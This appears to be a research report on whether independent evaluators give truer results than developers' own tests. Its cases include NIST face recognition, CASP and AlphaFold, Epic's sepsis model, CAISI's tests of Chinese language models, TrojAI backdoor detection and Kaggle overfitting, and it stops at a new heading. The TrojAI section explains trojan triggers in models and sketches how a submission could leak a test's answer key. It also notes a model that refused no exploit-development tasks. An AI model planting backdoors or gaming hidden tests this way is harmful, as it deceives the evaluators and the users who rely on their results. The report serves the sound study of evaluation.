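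Publishing results for different groups of people is a good example of what an outside evaluator can add. In 2019 NIST measured demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Few companies would have a commercial reason to publish such a comparison. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences remain.

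Truong and colleagues call NIST's approach the gold standard for testing face recognition, but rate the openness of its design as only moderate because outsiders can see little of the specific tasks. Relying on a single evaluator also means that a company with a new algorithm cannot get an official result while testing is paused. NIST paused its face and iris tests in the summer of 2025 to upgrade its computers, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

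### How far error rates have fallen

The miss rate in an identification test is the share of searches in which an algorithm fails to find a person who is in the database. NIST found that accuracy improved far more between 2013 and 2018 than between 2010 and 2013. By 2018, at least 30 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from late 2013. Developers told NIST that the gains came from deep convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning that had transformed image recognition. By early 2021, the best algorithm was substantially more accurate than any in NIST's 2019 report.

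How good the best algorithms looked in 2021 depended heavily on the conditions, as figures from Grother and colleagues show.

| Test conditions | Miss rate of the best algorithms |
|---|---|
| Good portraits, 12 million people in the database, correct person ranked first | Approaching 0.1% |
| Mugshots, 12 million people, false alarms allowed in only 1 of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database | 3–5% |
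| Pictures from kiosks, often cropped or with the head tilted down | Often above 20% |

A company could truthfully advertise the first figure to a customer who would get the third. NIST added the kiosk pictures only in December 2020, after results on good portraits had become nearly perfect. An evaluator can therefore make a test harder while keeping the photographs secret, but outsiders have to trust its choice of new material.

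Accuracy has continued to improve. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported in August that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 submission when identifying travelers at a border from visa photographs. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading algorithms are now so close in accuracy on older verification tests that companies compete more on difficult pictures and on performance across demographic groups.

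This record counts against the claim that builders need to inspect a test to learn from it. Companies improved greatly on photographs they had never seen, presumably because they had plenty of their own to practice on. Adaptive overfitting probably doesn't explain most of the gains, since a company gets at most three official scores a year on each test. It is unknown whether companies would have improved faster with access to their failures, though ROC's request suggests that at least one thought so.

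### The algorithm tested and the product sold

NIST's results describe the software that a company submitted, which may differ from what its customers receive. NIST's participation agreement calls the submissions "algorithm prototypes", and Grother and colleagues say they come from companies' research and development laboratories. A company could submit a version that is too slow or expensive to sell.

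Differences between versions can be large. Grother and colleagues mention two algorithms from the Japanese company NEC, one of which converted photographs into searchable form much faster but missed twenty times as many people. There may be good reasons to sell the faster one, but a customer who saw NEC's name near the top of the rankings and bought the wrong version would get a very different product.

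Vendors can reduce the confusion by saying exactly what NIST tested. In 2020 Rank One (later ROC) said it had submitted the same algorithm that was in version 1.22 of the software it sold to developers, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Customers could at least compare version numbers, but they still had to take the company's word that the two algorithms were identical.

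Another solution is to test the finished product. The Department of Homeland Security has done this at a facility in Maryland with commercial systems that check people's identities remotely. The systems had to authenticate identity documents, determine whether a selfie showed a live person, and match people to their photographs. The results varied, according to HSToday's *Identity technology challenges are accelerating long term results, S&T says*. Such a test covers parts of a product that NIST's face recognition rankings leave out. A product with an excellent face-matching algorithm can still let a fraudster through if it accepts a forged passport.

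## Do developers' own tests flatter their systems?

Most AI systems never go through anything like NIST's face recognition tests, so customers have to rely on the developers' own figures. If independent evaluators prevent inflated results, those figures should be higher than the ones outsiders get for the same systems, and they usually are. But the gap can have several causes, and some would remain no matter who ran the test.

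A developer might run many tests and publish only the best results, which is selective reporting. It might compare its carefully tuned system with rivals it has barely tuned. An independent evaluator might test the system on a different population, such as patients at another hospital. The system may also have overfitted.

### Everybody's method is the best

Computational biologists write software that finds patterns in gene and protein data. Journals and referees require them to compare each new method with existing ones, so inventors usually evaluate their own methods. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 such papers and found that the authors' own method usually came first. When a paper used more than two performance measures, though, most of the authors' methods were not best on all of them, so an author who wants a clear winner has a reason to use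 only one or two. The survey counted winners without retesting any methods, so it doesn't show how much the papers overstated their performance.

The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks about programs that match short pieces of DNA to their place in the genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger could conclude only that Bowtie was the best, a sensible inference because the speakers had no reason to favor it.

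*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) used similar reasoning to measure the bias. It studied software for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. Suppose the inventors of method B compare it with an older method, A, and somebody else later invents method C and compares it with both. The later paper then includes a comparison of A and B by people with no stake in either. The researchers found 27 relevant studies and counted how often the newer method in a pair beat the older one.

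| What they counted | Newer method wins, according to its inventors | Newer method wins, according to people with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result of each paper | 94.7% of 19 comparisons | 64.3% of 77 |
| Separate analyses within papers | 83.2% of 164 | 61.2% of 667 |

The neutral figures are above 50%, so newer methods did tend to be better. But anyone who read only the inventors' papers would have thought newer methods were almost certain to be better. The inventors' methods also won less often in separate analyses than overall. This fits the advice in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* to judge a method by several criteria, because hardly any method is best on all of them.

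These percentages are rough. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers came from inventors, and a narrow win counted as much as a large one. The comparisons also overlapped too much for the researchers to calculate margins of error.

Some of the gap probably comes from developers tuning competing methods less carefully than their own. Buchka and colleagues point out that developers will look for a bug when their new method does badly on a dataset, but may simply accept the result when an older method does badly. This can bias the comparison even if they don't intend it.

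Honest testing could also produce much of the gap. Suppose inventors test their methods fairly but on only a few datasets, so that luck decides the close comparisons, and they don't publish methods that lose. Nearly every published method will then have won its inventor's test, and many will lose when someone else repeats the test.

When people try many versions of a method, the best score can owe a lot to luck. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, took data on gene activity in tumors and healthy tissue and shuffled the labels, so that no method could do better than guessing. They then tried 124 variants of standard classifiers. On the prostate data, where a guess is wrong about half the time, the best variant was typically wrong only 41% of the time. Each of the 124 tests was fair, but a researcher who reported only the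 best result would have overstated the classifier's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

### CASP and the unpublished proteins

One alternative to self-assessment is an organized contest. The best-known example in biology is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which began in 1994 and has long had funding from the U.S. National Institutes of Health. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and CASP's entrants try to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids.

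Every two years, the organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. They release the sequences, and teams usually have about three weeks to submit predictions, while fully automatic systems get three days. Assessors who are not competing then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, seeing only a number for each team.

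CASP's teams run their own systems on their own computers. In most tests this would be risky, but the teams can't look up the right answers, because each one is either in a single laboratory's files or does not exist yet.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the size of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. If they are 40, 75, 90 and 95, the prediction scores 75.

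In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. Predictions that score around 90 are about as good as many experimental structures. The median error in its protein backbones was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

DeepMind could have compared AlphaFold with rival programs itself, but skeptics would have asked how carefully it had set up the rivals. At CASP, around 100 groups ran their own methods and had a strong incentive to run them well. Skeptics could also have suspected that AlphaFold was reproducing answers from its training data, since it was trained on a public archive of about 170,000 structures, but CASP's targets were not in that archive.

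The result was so good that the organizers wanted further proof that nobody was cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, supplied a membrane protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to determine for about ten years because it could not interpret its X-ray data. Using AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, the laboratory determined the structure in about half an hour. DeepMind could not have obtained the structure from anyone because nobody knew it, and the X-ray data provided a check on the prediction.

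CASP's test covered fewer than 100 proteins, and it did not show whether people outside DeepMind could get the same results. They could check this only after the company released the code in 2021. The anonymous numbers also didn't hide which predictions were AlphaFold's, because Lupas guessed from their accuracy. This probably mattered little, because a program calculates the main score.

### A sepsis warning that often failed

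Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to U.S. hospitals, offered its customers a model that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

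In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of only 0.63 from about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

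Weakly tuned rivals can't explain this gap, because Epic's figure didn't come from a comparison with another model. The difference in population probably explains much of it. Epic had developed the model on data from three health systems and supplied the same formula to every hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside validations have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The highest equals the top of Epic's own range, so the model seems to have done as well as advertised in at least one outside test, though it seems to have done no better than chance in another.

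Those tests also identified sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing records, while the Michigan researchers also used clinical criteria. Timing is another problem, because the model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the patient's risk score jumps at one o'clock, a test that uses each patient's highest score could credit the model with predicting what the doctor already suspected.

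Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on local data, using a standard definition of sepsis. In a test on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Performance varied widely between institutions and the share of correct alerts was low, so the study recommends that each hospital test the model. Michigan's researchers were independent of Epic, but their AUC of 0.63 was a poor predictor of the model's performance at other hospitals.

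### Language models and the government's tests

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial AI models and has compared some of its results with the developers' own. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's figures showed the model performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that its performance was closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

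| Test | Available to the public? | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | Yes | 96–97 | 92–95 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Yes | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security puzzles) | Yes | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44 | 60 |
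| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46 | 63 |

CAISI found no sign that DeepSeek had inflated individual scores, and reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond. The large differences are on the security puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so its absence from DeepSeek's results is not evidence of selective reporting. Several of the public tests are also too easy to distinguish the best models. Two models that both score above 90% could still differ greatly on harder problems. Contamination may also have raised scores on the public tests, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 did badly on the security puzzles, which are public too.

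Repeating a developer's benchmark is a limited check. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and CAISI confirmed only the first when it reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score. If the model had memorized the answers, CAISI would have got the same high score as the developer.

The eight-month estimate depends on how CAISI combines its tests. CAISI uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty, and gives five subject areas equal weight. Computer security and abstract reasoning each had only one of the nine tests in the main results, but counted as much as mathematics, which had three. DeepSeek V4 is strong in mathematics and weak in the other two areas, so different weights could have made the lag look shorter. However, CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not choose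 them based on DeepSeek's results.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar gap for another Chinese model. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, so the gap was not limited to a secret test. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best downloadable model for coding when Z.ai released it.

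Z.ai reported no results on cyberattack skills, safeguards against misuse or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. CAISI tested all three. The model refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, a result that a company might well prefer not to publicize. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, which Z.ai would presumably have been glad to report. Developers may report no results for a test simply because they never ran it.

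An outside evaluator can also make a system look worse than it is. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai. CAISI says the scores it measures on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, its software tools and its limits on how much text a model can process. If CAISI had not followed Z.ai's recommended settings, it might have reported a larger gap between its scores and Z.ai's, and mistaken the effect of its own setup for exaggeration by the developer.

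CAISI has no stake in DeepSeek or Z.ai, but the government it works for has a stake in how their models compare with American ones. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration ordered a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, presented the results as proof of American dominance. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, those models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. But CAISI's later report on DeepSeek V4 found that model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, so CAISI has been willing to publish findings that don't suit the administration's message.

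CAISI may not get many more chances to evaluate developers' systems independently. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main government contact for testing, which presumably gives it a reason to stay on good terms with American developers.

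### Which causes an independent evaluator removes

Selective reporting is the best reason to bring in an independent evaluator, since readers can't check what a developer left out. An outsider who chooses the tests beforehand and publishes every result prevents this.

An independent evaluator has no reason to neglect a developer's rivals, but it may set up all the systems badly. CASP avoids this by letting each team run its own method. CAISI did something similar when it used Z.ai's prompt. Both comparisons are fairer because developers take part, so very strict separation could make this problem worse.

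Ten hospitals that each test the sepsis model on their own patients will learn more about where it works than one fully independent laboratory with a single set of records, because independence doesn't account for differences between patient populations. It wouldn't matter much if Epic's staff helped with the tests, as long as the hospitals published all the results.

Overfitting will show up on any fresh data, including the developer's. In 2021 DeepMind tested AlphaFold on about 3,000 protein chains that were newer than its training data and not closely related to the proteins in it. The median error was about 1.5 ångströms, worse than the 1 ångström it had achieved in the CASP contest. The new test was probably harder, because it scored whole chains while CASP scored separate sections of them. DeepMind also had less to prove by then, having already won the contest. Still, the developer's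 own test gave a less flattering result than the outsiders' test.

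## Do teams overfit a test they cannot see? TrojAI, Kaggle and ImageNet

In theory, developers can overfit to hidden data through the scores they get back from repeated submissions. If teams often do this, evaluators need tight limits on feedback and a steady supply of fresh test items, but if they rarely do, some of the money spent on separation achieves very little. The best evidence from a government program comes from TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), which IARPA launched in 2019. TrojAI's evaluators checked for overfitting themselves.

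### Tests made of AI models

A trojan is a hidden backdoor in an AI model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In an example from IARPA's *TrojAI*, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could be made to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The performers built detectors, programs that examine a finished AI model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. Each test item was therefore an AI model.

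IARPA contracted with four lead performers: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Separate organizations did the testing: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Outside teams could also submit detectors.

The program ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. In Round 1, the models sorted artificial traffic signs into five classes, and the trigger was a colored polygon on the sign. Half the models had a trojan. NIST gave out 1,000 models for training, used 100 as the test set and kept 100 as the holdout set. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware and large language models.

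Making a test this way took a lot of computing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, counts 19,264 models in the training, test and holdout sets. The evaluators trained another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to use. Even a fairly simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor, so a new test set of 288 such models would occupy one processor for two to four months.

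### Sealed software

A performer packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needed to run, and shared the file with NIST. NIST's system copied it to a virtual machine with no network connection, ran it on the hidden models one at a time and posted the overall score on a public leaderboard. The evaluators considered sending the test models to the performers instead, but decided against it because people could then have examined the models by hand, and the program's goal was automatic detection.

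TrojAI performers could submit about once every 12 hours, depending on how busy the server was. At that rate a team could make 100 submissions in 50 days, far more often than NIST's face recognition tests allow. The limit mainly protected the server, and teams could still submit often enough for adaptive overfitting.

Along with a score, NIST gave each team counts of its detector's right and wrong answers at 101 probability thresholds, according to *Submission*, NIST's instructions for entrants. A dishonest team could have programmed its container to calculate a number from each model file and return it as the probability. The counts would then have shown which numbers belonged to models with trojans, and about ten such submissions could have revealed most of the answer key. There is no sign that anyone tried this, and the holdout set would have exposed a detector that relied on the stolen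 answers.

The arrangement made a lot of extra work for performers. Researchers usually fix their code as they run it, but a sealed container has to run unattended on someone else's machine. If a container wouldn't start, the team had to rebuild it, upload it, wait up to ten minutes for NIST's system to detect it, and then wait again for the result. NIST provided example code and a separate server for trial runs on public data, with a limit of 30 minutes. On the real test, NIST suppressed the container's log messages because they could have leaked information about the hidden models, so a team whose detector failed only on those models had little to help it find the problem.

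NIST also limited how long detectors could run. For Round 3, it allowed 36 hours for 288 models, or seven and a half minutes each. If a detector ran out of time, NIST entered a probability of 50% for every model the detector had not reached. From Round 9, teams also had to list their detector's adjustable settings in a standard format and include a mode for retraining it on new models. These requirements let the evaluators rerun old detectors on new data years later, though they did not make the detectors more accurate. The evaluators could not have done this if performers had tested their own systems and sent in the results.

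### A score that punished confidence

TrojAI's main score at first was cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. If a detector gives probability p to the right answer, its loss on that model is −ln p, and its score is the average over all the models. A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. To beat a round, a detector had to score below 0.3465, half that.

Suppose a detector classifies 90 out of 100 models correctly and always reports the same confidence in its answer. The table shows how its score depends on that confidence.

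| Confidence reported | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss | Beats the round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 | No |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.362 | No |

The detector makes the same ten mistakes in every row. Its loss is lowest when it reports 90%, which is how often it is right. Cross-entropy therefore rewards calibration, meaning that a detector's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The early detectors were reasonably accurate but badly calibrated, and Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities. Teams also learned to clip the probabilities, for example by changing every answer above 90% to 90%, to limit the loss from any single mistake.

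Whether this time was wasted depends on what the detector is for. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) points out that cross-entropy measures both accuracy and calibration, which makes it a harder test than the AUC. Someone deciding whether to install a model in a power station would want to know how far to trust a detector's warning. But clipping can improve a detector's score without making it better at finding trojans, and IARPA was mainly paying for better detection.

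The program later made the AUC its main measure. The AUC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on how well a detector ranks models with trojans above clean ones. A detector that gave every model with a trojan a 51% probability of having one, and every clean model 50%, would have a perfect AUC of 1, but its cross-entropy loss would be 0.68, hardly better than guessing. A user who saw only the 51% would not know that it indicated a trojan.

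### Round 1: five passes and two misses

By late July 2020, five submissions from four teams had beaten the threshold on Round 1's test set. NIST then ran them on the holdout set, where three of the five beat the threshold again (NIST, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, 2020).

| Team | Holdout loss | 95% confidence interval | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first submission | 0.225 | 0.127–0.323 | 0.97 |
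| IceTorch, second submission | 0.233 | 0.150–0.317 | 0.97 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.164–0.398 | 0.92 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.276–0.523 | 0.90 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.287–0.541 | 0.89 |

NIST published a single number for each confidence interval and did not say whether it was the full width or the distance from the score to either end. The table uses the second reading, which fits the data better. A detector that reported 85% confidence every time and was wrong on 14 of 100 models would have a loss of 0.405, with a 95% interval extending 0.118 to either side. That is close to the 0.123 NIST gave for trojaicy.

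NIST concluded that the teams "collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset", because several had passed on new data. IceTorch's results support this conclusion, since both of its intervals lie entirely below the 0.3465 threshold. The other three intervals include the threshold, so Perspecta's pass is as uncertain as the two misses.

Chance could easily explain the misses. If a detector is 90% confident in its predictions, each extra mistake among 100 models adds 0.022 to its loss. The two detectors missed the threshold by 0.053 and 0.067, equivalent to about two or three extra mistakes each. They also ranked the models nearly as well as Perspecta's detector did, so overconfidence may account for part of their loss.

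Selection probably contributed as well. NIST ran the holdout test only on submissions that had already passed, and some of those would have passed by luck. If ten detectors all had a true loss of 0.40, about two of them would score below 0.3465 by chance on a test of 100 models. On the holdout set, those two would score about 0.40 on average. This is roughly what happened to trojaicy and Cassandra-XF, and it could have happened even if neither team had learned anything from earlier scores.

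Some adaptive overfitting could still have gone unnoticed. Chance could explain a gap of up to about 0.17 between trojaicy's test and holdout losses, so demonstrating that it overfit would have required a test loss below about 0.23, as good as IceTorch's loss on the holdout set.

A mistake in the test data makes the comparison even less certain. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the documentation for Round 1, warns that a software bug left two of the 100 test models without the trojans they were supposed to contain. NIST lists no such error in the holdout set. The error would have added 0.044 to the test loss of a detector that correctly judged both models clean with 90% confidence. This made the test set look harder than it was, which could have hidden some overfitting.

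*Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) announced that the test set had grown to 288 models and that the leaderboard now showed confidence intervals. With 288 models instead of 100, the intervals are about 40% narrower.

### One team over four rounds

Perspecta, which later worked with Purdue and Rutgers universities, is the only team whose test and holdout losses are easy to compare across several rounds. The user jiachengyu posted these losses on the Chinese code-sharing site OpenI, with the code for one submission from each round.

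| Round | Models in each set | Test loss | Holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 144 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 288 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The detector did worse on the holdout set in two rounds and better in the other two. The average loss was 0.315 on the test sets and 0.328 on the holdout sets. If the team picked these submissions for their good test scores, selection alone should have produced some gap, which leaves very little for adaptive overfitting to explain. In Round 2 the detector would have passed on the test set and failed on the holdout set, but its AUC only fell from 0.89 to 0.87.

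### The evaluators' own check

For the final report, the evaluators went back to Round 4, the last of the first series of image rounds. They ran detectors on all of that round's training, test and holdout models and plotted how each team's losses changed from one submission to the next. If a team had overfitted to the training models, its training loss would be much lower than its test and holdout losses. If it had overfitted to the test models through the leaderboard, its test loss would be much lower than its holdout loss.

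They found the first pattern but not the second. After a poor start, the Perspecta team made three submissions that did very well on the training models and badly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round. SRI's main team made a similar change in its last submission. In both cases the test and holdout losses improved together, as they should if the detectors had really improved.

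This evidence is useful but limited. Reese and colleagues show results for three teams in one round, and two of the three belonged to SRI's group. One of these never came close to beating the round, so it had no good test score that overfitting might explain. The evaluators judged the gaps from graphs and report no formal test. With 288 models in each set, a single submission's gap would have to reach about 0.1, equivalent to four or five extra mistakes per 100 models, to clearly exceed chance. The evaluators could have missed a smaller gap.

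However, the final report also contains a hint of overfitting. Combining several detectors improved results on the test data, but not always on the holdout data. Reese managed the program and had evaluators and performers as co-authors, so they all had some interest in a favorable conclusion. But NIST released the test and holdout models for the early rounds, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

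### Kaggle's hidden rankings

Kaggle's competitions offer far more data on overfitting. Each has a public leaderboard during the contest and a private one, scored on separate data, at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two leaderboards in more than 100 competitions and found little overfitting, even though entrants had scored their work against the public data many times.

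There are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with nearly 2,000 participants on finding signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in collision data. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. It said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. A graph of its results has a sharp peak on the public data and no matching peak on the private data. This was adaptive overfitting, which showed up when the team was scored on the private data. But the top ten teams had similar scores, so falling seven places did not require a large drop in performance.

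*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a newer study of 15 years of competitions, plots several with large differences between public and private scores. Some were chosen because they had the largest differences, so they don't show how common the problem is. Scores can also differ without overfitting. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the top 50 entries generally did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the reverse of what overfitting would produce. They attributed this to chance differences in the number of hard examples.

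A small private set can also produce a misleading change in rank. *MS MARCO* (2021) checked the leaderboard for a search task by running the entries on 45 additional queries. The entry that led on the 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. Ranks varied widely with only 45 queries, and in a close contest that variation could only lower the leader's rank or leave it unchanged.

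### ImageNet rebuilt

For years, image recognition researchers measured progress on the same two test collections, with no independent evaluator. ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and CIFAR-10 contains very small pictures of ten kinds. Researchers had the test images and the answers, and they repeatedly chose designs that scored well on them, which should have made overfitting easy.

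*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested existing models on a new test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same researchers, repeated the exercise with a new ImageNet test set, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

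The pattern of these drops suggests that overfitting did not cause them. Researchers had been tuning their designs to the old images for longer by the time they built the later models, so if tuning had caused the drops, the later models should have lost the most. Instead, they lost less than the older ones. Suppose an older model scores 70% on the original images and 56% on the new ones, while a later model scores 80% and 67%. The later model is 10 points better on the old test and 11 points better on the new one, so its full improvement carried over to the new images. The actual results followed this pattern, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests.

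Recht and colleagues concluded that the models were sensitive to small differences between the old and new pictures. The original test was still a good guide to which model was best, but its accuracy figures were too high for the new pictures.

These results are old, and developers can now automate far more of the tuning. But automation need not cause overfitting. In Bertran and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI agents did not overfit when they had no access to the validation data.

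Researchers don't seem to have overfitted much to ImageNet, even though it had neither separation nor secrecy, which suggests that neither is necessary to prevent adaptive overfitting. The most likely explanation is that most researchers were testing general ideas about image recognition rather than looking for quirks in particular pictures. They also had no government contract that depended on the result. TrojAI's performers did, and they don't seem to have overfitted much either, but they knew that NIST had a holdout set.

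### Good at one round, poor at the next

Over-specialization was a much bigger problem in TrojAI. The evaluators took detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 and ran each one on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, and the Round 3 models differed from those in Round 2 only in adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered to fool it.

Many detectors that did well in their own round did badly in others. Detectors from a team at ARM and the University of California San Diego did well in Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4. SRI's Round 4 detectors did not generalize to Rounds 2 and 3. A holdout set would not have revealed this, because NIST made each round's holdout models the same way as its test models.

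Reese and colleagues see signs of progress in the Perspecta team. Its Round 2 detectors worked a little on Round 3 and poorly on Round 4. Some of its Round 4 detectors also did well on Round 2 and tolerably on Round 3, but the team had already seen training models from those rounds. No team's Round 2 or Round 3 detectors did well on Round 4, which came after they were built, and that result matters more to someone who needs to detect next year's trojans.

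A later experiment tested detectors on weaker trojans, whose triggers work only some of the time. In a round on models that answer questions about a text, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, four teams had a perfect AUC of 1 on the original test set, but on 12 models with weaker trojans their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. The original test set also had only 12 models, and the round had no holdout set, so the perfect scores were weaker evidence of the detectors' ability than they seemed.

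The difficulty arises partly because an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible models. The evaluators estimated that the settings they could vary in Round 4 allowed about 900 million combinations, and they tested about 300. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset in question and do not measure a detector's general quality.

The TrojAI performers probably built narrow systems more because of the goal they were given than because someone else ran the test. IARPA asked them to beat one round at a time, and they did. Critics of strict separation would expect narrow systems from a program like this one, but performers who ran their own tests would have had the same reason to specialize, given the same goal. The TrojAI performers also weren't short of information, since NIST supplied training models and published descriptions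 of how it had designed each round.

A better goal would have been to score each detector on the next round's models as well as those from its own round. NIST could have done this with little extra work because it already had the sealed containers. When Round 3 opened, NIST automatically tested the new models with every container that teams were still sharing.

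## How much do scores rise when test material is in the training data?

NIST hid TrojAI's test items from the performers, but most tests of language models are public. Developers train their models on text from much of the web, so a model may learn the answers without anyone intending it. If hiding the test data is what keeps results accurate, scores on public tests should be inflated even when the evaluator is independent. Scores often are inflated, by amounts ranging from nothing measurable to more than 20 percentage points.

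### Copies, near-duplicates and answers found online

Suppose a mathematics test asks, "Three boxes hold 12 pencils each. Ana takes 7 pencils. How many are left?" The answer is 3 × 12 − 7 = 29. An exact copy is the same question, word for word, in the training data. A near-duplicate is the same problem with different details, for example four buses that carry 30 passengers each, where 9 passengers get off. A model that learns to solve the bus problem can also solve the pencil problem. A model trained on neither may still find the pencil question and its answer online during the test, if it can search the web.

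Developers usually look for exact copies by searching the training data for long runs of words, such as 13 in a row, that also appear in a test question. Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely do this. They can instead try to get the model to reproduce the test, or compare its scores on the original questions with its scores on reworded or new ones.

A search for matching words will miss the bus problem. To find near-duplicates, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same problem. The paper also tested the filters that several AI developers have described, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

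Answers found online are the easiest to detect, because an evaluator can read the log of pages that the model opened.

### Training on a known number of copies

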